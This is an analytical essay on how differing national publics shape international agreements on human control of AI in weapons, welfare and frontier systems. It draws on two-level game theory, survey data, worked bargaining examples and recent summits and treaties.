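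A large win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home, makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, because the other side knows he or she can concede more. A small win-set can be an advantage in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A German minister could use the same tactic by saying that German voters will accept nothing weaker than human approval of every attack.

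The tactic is risky because governments may decide not to make concessions if they expect a partner to break its promise because it cannot get the agreement ratified. Putnam calls this kind of broken promise involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating.

### A worked example

Rules on human control could be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10. At 0, AI acts with no human role. At 2, a person reviews decisions afterwards. At 5, a person can veto them, at 8 a person must approve each one, and at 10 people decide without AI. The numbers in between stand for mixtures, such as approval for some cases and a veto for the rest. Hypothetical country A would accept any rule from 6 to 10, country B from 2 to 7, and country C from 0 to 5.

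| Parties | Highest minimum | Lowest maximum | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 7 | 6 to 7 |
| B and C | 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| A and C | 6 | 5 | None |
| A, B and C | 6 | 5 | None |

An agreement is possible when the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. A and B can agree on 6 to 7, but no value is acceptable to all three countries. On a single scale like this, three countries fail to agree only if two of them could not agree on their own. Here those two are A and C, so a campaign to change minds in country B would not produce an agreement. Either A has to lower its minimum to 5 or C has to raise its maximum to 6.

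The voting method matters as much as the ranges. If two of the three countries could adopt the rule on human control, A and B would set it at 6 or 7 over C's objection. Under consensus, C could block them, as Russia did in the Geneva weapons talks.

The three countries may still agree if they split the rule by type of decision. Suppose their ranges are as follows:

| Country | Lethal force | Welfare claims |
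|---|---|---|
| A | 8 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
| B | 4 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| C | 0 to 9 | 0 to 1 |
| All three | 8 to 9 | None |

Each country's two minimums average to its minimum in the first example, and its two maximums average to its maximum, so no country has become more willing to compromise overall. But all three can now require human approval of every attack, because even C, which would tolerate full autonomy in war, does not mind a strict rule there. Its public objects instead to slower welfare payments. Countries negotiating a single rule for both types of decision would have missed this.

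A and B could still agree between themselves on 4 to 5 for welfare claims. They could also bring in C by writing the welfare rule as a minimum, which lets each country be stricter at home. If A's voters care only about how officials treat their own claims, A can sign a minimum of 1 and continue to require more itself. The three countries would then have a common minimum again, but one so low that it changes almost nothing.

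Weapons are different because A's soldiers might have to fight C's. A minimum of 1 would let C use autonomous weapons against them, so A has good reason to insist on a level that also restricts C. Differences between publics are therefore easier to accept in civil decisions, where one country's rule has little effect on people in another.

### A permissive public does not block a strict rule

The main objection to the idea that differing publics will complicate an agreement is that a public can accept decisions by AI without demanding them. Country C's public, for example, would accept full autonomy for lethal force, but would also accept human approval of every attack. A public this permissive leaves its government free to sign a strict rule, since only a public that opposes the rule can block it.

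In the example, a strict rule fails because it requires more human control than somebody would accept, but surveys mostly measure the least human control people would accept. Someone's willingness to let an AI doctor make a diagnosis shows how little human control they would tolerate, but not how much. Many Swiss respondents, for example, accepted decisions by AI but still preferred to include a person.

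Recent diplomacy also supports the objection. The Chinese public is among the most accepting of AI in the world, and the American public is much warier. Yet The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the two countries' Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping wanted AI to stay "always under human control", while Donald Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The two leaders' remarks did not follow their publics' attitudes. The remarks were general, however, and neither leader offered to accept a specific rule.

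The objection is weaker where a rule has drawbacks that people can see. The American drone experiment suggests that a requirement for a person to choose every target might lose support if machines became clearly more accurate. The Chinese health code study suggests that people can also oppose human control because they distrust those who would exercise it. But neither study included questions about an agreement.

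A permissive public gives its government no reason to press for a strict rule, and organised groups then have more influence. An army may want faster weapons, and a finance ministry may not want to pay officials to check welfare claims that software could settle. Such groups can shrink what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, even if most voters would accept the agreement.

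An international agreement can also affect domestic politics. Putnam describes the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to decontrol oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy for domestic reasons but needed foreign pressure to help get it through. Officials who want people to check welfare decisions could similarly use an international agreement against their own finance ministry, and a public willing to let AI decide would be unlikely to oppose them.

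### Ratification

Formal ratification gives opponents their clearest chance to stop an agreement. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block a treaty that most Americans support. A small group of voters with strong views can therefore matter more than a large, indifferent majority, especially if most of the group support the same party.

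Governments can avoid a Senate vote by not making a treaty. In November 2026, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Senators cannot reject an understanding like this, but it is not legally binding, and a later president can drop it without their approval.

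### The same words, read differently

Bessent's description of the understanding leaves unclear whether it covers all military decisions or only major ones. He said that "humans should always be involved" in any military decision made by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. But in the same sentence he said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later said that no major operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

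The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. Being "involved" could also mean anything from approving each target to only launching the operation. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Vague wording makes it easier for governments to sign, because each can present the reading that suits its public. On the 0-to-10 scale, country A could tell its voters that "human control" means 8, while country C tells its voters that it means 5. The agreement then appears to fall within both countries' win-sets. The disagreement returns as soon as A discovers how C runs its systems, and by then each government has promised its own reading to its voters.

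A welfare office that defines "human control" as approval would keep paying claimants until an official agreed to stop their benefit. An office that defines it as only later review would stop the benefit first, leaving claimants without money until an appeal succeeded. Both offices could report to an international body that their decisions are under human control.

### Enforcement where the public tolerates drift

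Even governments that read a rule the same way may apply it differently. Suppose an official must approve 400 welfare decisions in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, so the official will probably approve whatever the system proposes, even though the country still complies on paper.

How long this lasts could depend on public opinion. If people care whether an official really looks at their case, they are more likely to complain, sue, or support politicians who promise more staff. If they are content to let the machine decide, nobody may object. So even if a permissive public did not prevent its government from signing the agreement, it could still weaken it years later without anyone deciding to break it.

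Public attitudes may affect how well a rule on human control is enforced, but this is a conjecture, since surveys of attitudes to AI do not measure how officials apply a rule. Courts, journalists and trade unions may also enforce the rule where most people are indifferent. And public dislike of AI does not guarantee enforcement, because few voters know how carefully an official reads a file, and the public will rarely have such information about weapons.

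### Distrust of other countries

Voters who want a strict rule may still oppose an agreement if they expect other countries to break it. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table gives the median, the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking.

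| Regulator | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, while 76% did not. In Japan, 7% trusted China. Americans were divided about the European Union, which 43% trusted and 40% did not, and about their own country, which 44% trusted and 47% did not. An American president who proposed a strict agreement with China would therefore have to persuade people who distrust China, many of whom also distrust their own regulators.

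Trust was higher in some countries where people were keen on AI. At least six in ten people in India, Nigeria, Kenya and Israel trusted the United States. In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, more people trusted China than distrusted it. Within countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to trust foreign regulators more. In Mexico, for example, 56% of those mainly excited trusted China, compared with 32% of those mainly concerned.

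People who worry about AI are the most likely to want strict rules and the least likely to believe that other countries will regulate it well. They may demand both strict limits and inspections, while more enthusiastic publics see little need for either. That would make an agreement harder to negotiate than the gaps in acceptance alone suggest.

A simple calculation shows why distrust matters more when cheating is dangerous. Say that voters gain 1 unit if both armies keep humans in control, and lose 3 units if only their own army does. With no agreement, they gain and lose nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other side complies, the agreement is worth having when:

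*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3

Voters should accept the agreement only if they think the other side is more than 75% likely to comply. If inspections would reveal cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 1 unit, that threshold falls to 50%. But human approval is hard to inspect, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without it, and the difference may be a software setting that an inspector sees only on the day of the visit.

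Pew measured trust in countries to regulate AI, which is different from *p*. A person can doubt that China regulates its companies well and still expect its army to keep a promise that serves Chinese interests. Pew also did not survey China, so its figures cover only one side of the most important relationship. Trust also depended heavily on people's general opinion of a country. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. A better or worse relationship between two governments could therefore change these answers even if neither government changed how it treats AI.

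Countries that deeply distrust each other can still reach agreements. Washington and Moscow signed nuclear arms treaties during the Cold War and relied partly on satellites and inspections to check compliance. Similarly, a wary public may accept a narrow rule on human control that inspectors can check before it accepts a broad one that they cannot.

### The Martens clause

Public opinion could also matter through existing law. The Martens clause dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899. Its modern version says that where treaties do not cover a case, people in war remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons violate the clause. It also argues that the opinions of the public and of governments can show what the public conscience requires, which would make polls a form of legal evidence.

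States disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant. Britain accepted that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it, but denied that the clause alone could make a weapon illegal. Under either argument, the polls showing opposition to autonomous weapons would not be enough to ban them.

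Appeals to the public conscience also raise the question of whose conscience counts. The political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that an analysis of 500 Americans' comments suggested that opponents of autonomous weapons saw the matter as one of conscience. It adds that diplomats who wrote of a public conscience probably meant world opinion, not one country's. The averages in the Ipsos polls give each country the same weight, whatever its population. Weighting the 2020–21 results for India and China by population puts opposition at about 44% across the two countries, which contain more than a third of humanity. The figure is only a rough guide because the Indian sample is limited, but it shows that majority opposition worldwide is less certain than the polls' average implies.

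Critics also doubt that polls measure conscience. Good Authority, another political science site, summarises the objection that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard. ICRC (2017), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, notes that most polls have found people deeply disturbed by autonomous weapons, but sees obvious problems in treating majority opinion as the answer.

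Survey results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) criticises an experiment by Michael Horowitz that told respondents about the practical advantages of autonomous weapons but did not raise moral concerns. It argues that this design measures when people will set their morals aside rather than what those morals are. The same criticism would apply to the later drone experiment, in which many people changed sides after reading about accuracy. But an informed judgment about civilian deaths is also a moral judgment, so the answers people gave before reading about accuracy are not obviously closer to their conscience.

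The argument from the Martens clause would be stronger if publics in different countries shared an opposition to autonomous lethal force, and weaker if their views differed widely. The clause applies only to war, so it has little bearing on AI doctors or AI decisions on welfare claims.

### How far opinion constrains authoritarian governments

The available evidence suggests that authoritarian governments respond selectively to public opinion, so surveys in China or Russia may still be useful to negotiators. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help with welfare to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply if the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but not if the writer claimed to be a loyal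 party member.

The experiment suggests that local officials respond to discontent that could cause them trouble. A welfare system that wrongly cut off many families might produce such discontent. People might then press for human review or, where they distrust officials, for less human discretion. Very few people will organise a protest over whether an officer approves a drone's targets. Public opinion in an authoritarian country is therefore more likely to affect the civil part of an agreement than the military part.

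Leaders have more freedom in foreign policy, though it is not unlimited. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested how Chinese respondents judged their government in territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. So Chinese leaders may lose public approval by backing down, and they can reduce that loss by explaining their decision well. A government with that much influence over how its decisions are explained could probably persuade the public to accept either a strict or a lenient rule on AI.

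Even when public opinion doesn't constrain a government, its army or ruling party may. Either can block an agreement, as the Japanese military could in 1930, and opinion polls would not reveal that risk. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a report from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names both polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule in authoritarian states as possible obstacles to nuclear treaties. A strongman may be able to abandon an agreement as easily as he signed it.

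### A shared minimum for lethal and nuclear decisions

For negotiators who accept that publics differ, the narrowest option is a common minimum that covers only the gravest decisions, as in the worked example. The decision to use nuclear weapons is the most promising case. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control it. Leaders have no obvious interest in handing that decision to a machine, especially those who want to keep power in their own hands.

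The 2024 statement is a political declaration without inspections or penalties. Perry World House judged in November 2026 that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Shenzhen summit did not change that. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Vladimir Putin said the summit declaration would not force countries to comply.

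Public opinion has little to do with this gap. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. If governments did formalise the promise, the harder question would be what AI may do before a human decides. If an AI system reports an attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still makes the final choice but may have no way to check whether the attack is real.

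Countries would find it harder to agree on a minimum level of human control over lethal force in general than over nuclear weapons, because armies expect real advantages from autonomous weapons and already use AI-assisted ones. However, Perry World House considers the common worry that an agreement would quickly become outdated exaggerated. Armies absorb new technology slowly, so the capabilities covered by an agreement reached now would change over years rather than months, even if AI models change faster.

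### Tiers by stakes

The European Union's AI Act bases its requirements on how much harm a system could do. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in welfare, policing and the courts. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This is closer to a power to veto decisions than a duty to approve them. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the article also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

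These tiers let legislators require approval where mistakes are most serious without slowing every routine decision. They also match what people want in some surveys, such as the Global Dialogues, where participants firmly rejected AI judges but were more relaxed about routine rules. It is difficult to agree on which decisions belong in which tier. A prison sentence is easy to place, but cutting off a benefit is harder because a government may consider it routine even when it is disastrous for the family that depends on it.

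The Act is only a partial model for an international agreement. No single member state could have vetoed it, because the Union adopts such laws by a qualified majority, currently at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. That allowed one law to cover publics that differ considerably. Pew found that about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the Union to regulate AI, but only about four in ten in Greece and Italy did. The Act also excludes military systems. National authorities do much of the enforcement, so human oversight could still become stricter in one member state than in another. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for many systems to as late as December 2027.

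### National discretion

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, took a more flexible approach in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention requires adequate oversight suited to the context and the risk, but does not specify whether a person must approve decisions or only be able to stop them. Governments can choose how to apply its principles to private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence.

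This flexibility makes the convention easier for countries with different publics to accept. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed it on the first day, in September 2024. A state is not bound until it ratifies, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Neither China nor India took part in the negotiations, so the convention is not evidence that its wording would satisfy the publics most accepting of AI.

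National discretion therefore suits civil decisions better than military ones. But it also lets a government satisfy the agreement while changing almost nothing about what it already does.

### Oversight of the most advanced AI

A human-control requirement for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would have to cover more than individual decisions. Training a model involves too many steps for people to approve each one, but a rule could require that people be able to stop a system, or that developers pass safety checks before building a stronger one. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement that scientists and former politicians launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do.

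The United States and China have agreed on much less. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet from September 2026 announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments could use the channel to warn each other that a system has escaped control, but it does not oblige either to keep its systems under control.

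Surveys about AI doctors and welfare offices are weak evidence of what publics would accept here. The closest evidence comes from the 47-country trust survey, which found broad support for some kind of international law on AI. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the systems in question. In most countries Pew surveyed, however, more people distrusted each of these governments to regulate AI than trusted it. Other governments would therefore have a reason to ask for a say in oversight, even if their own publics are happy to let AI decide a great deal.
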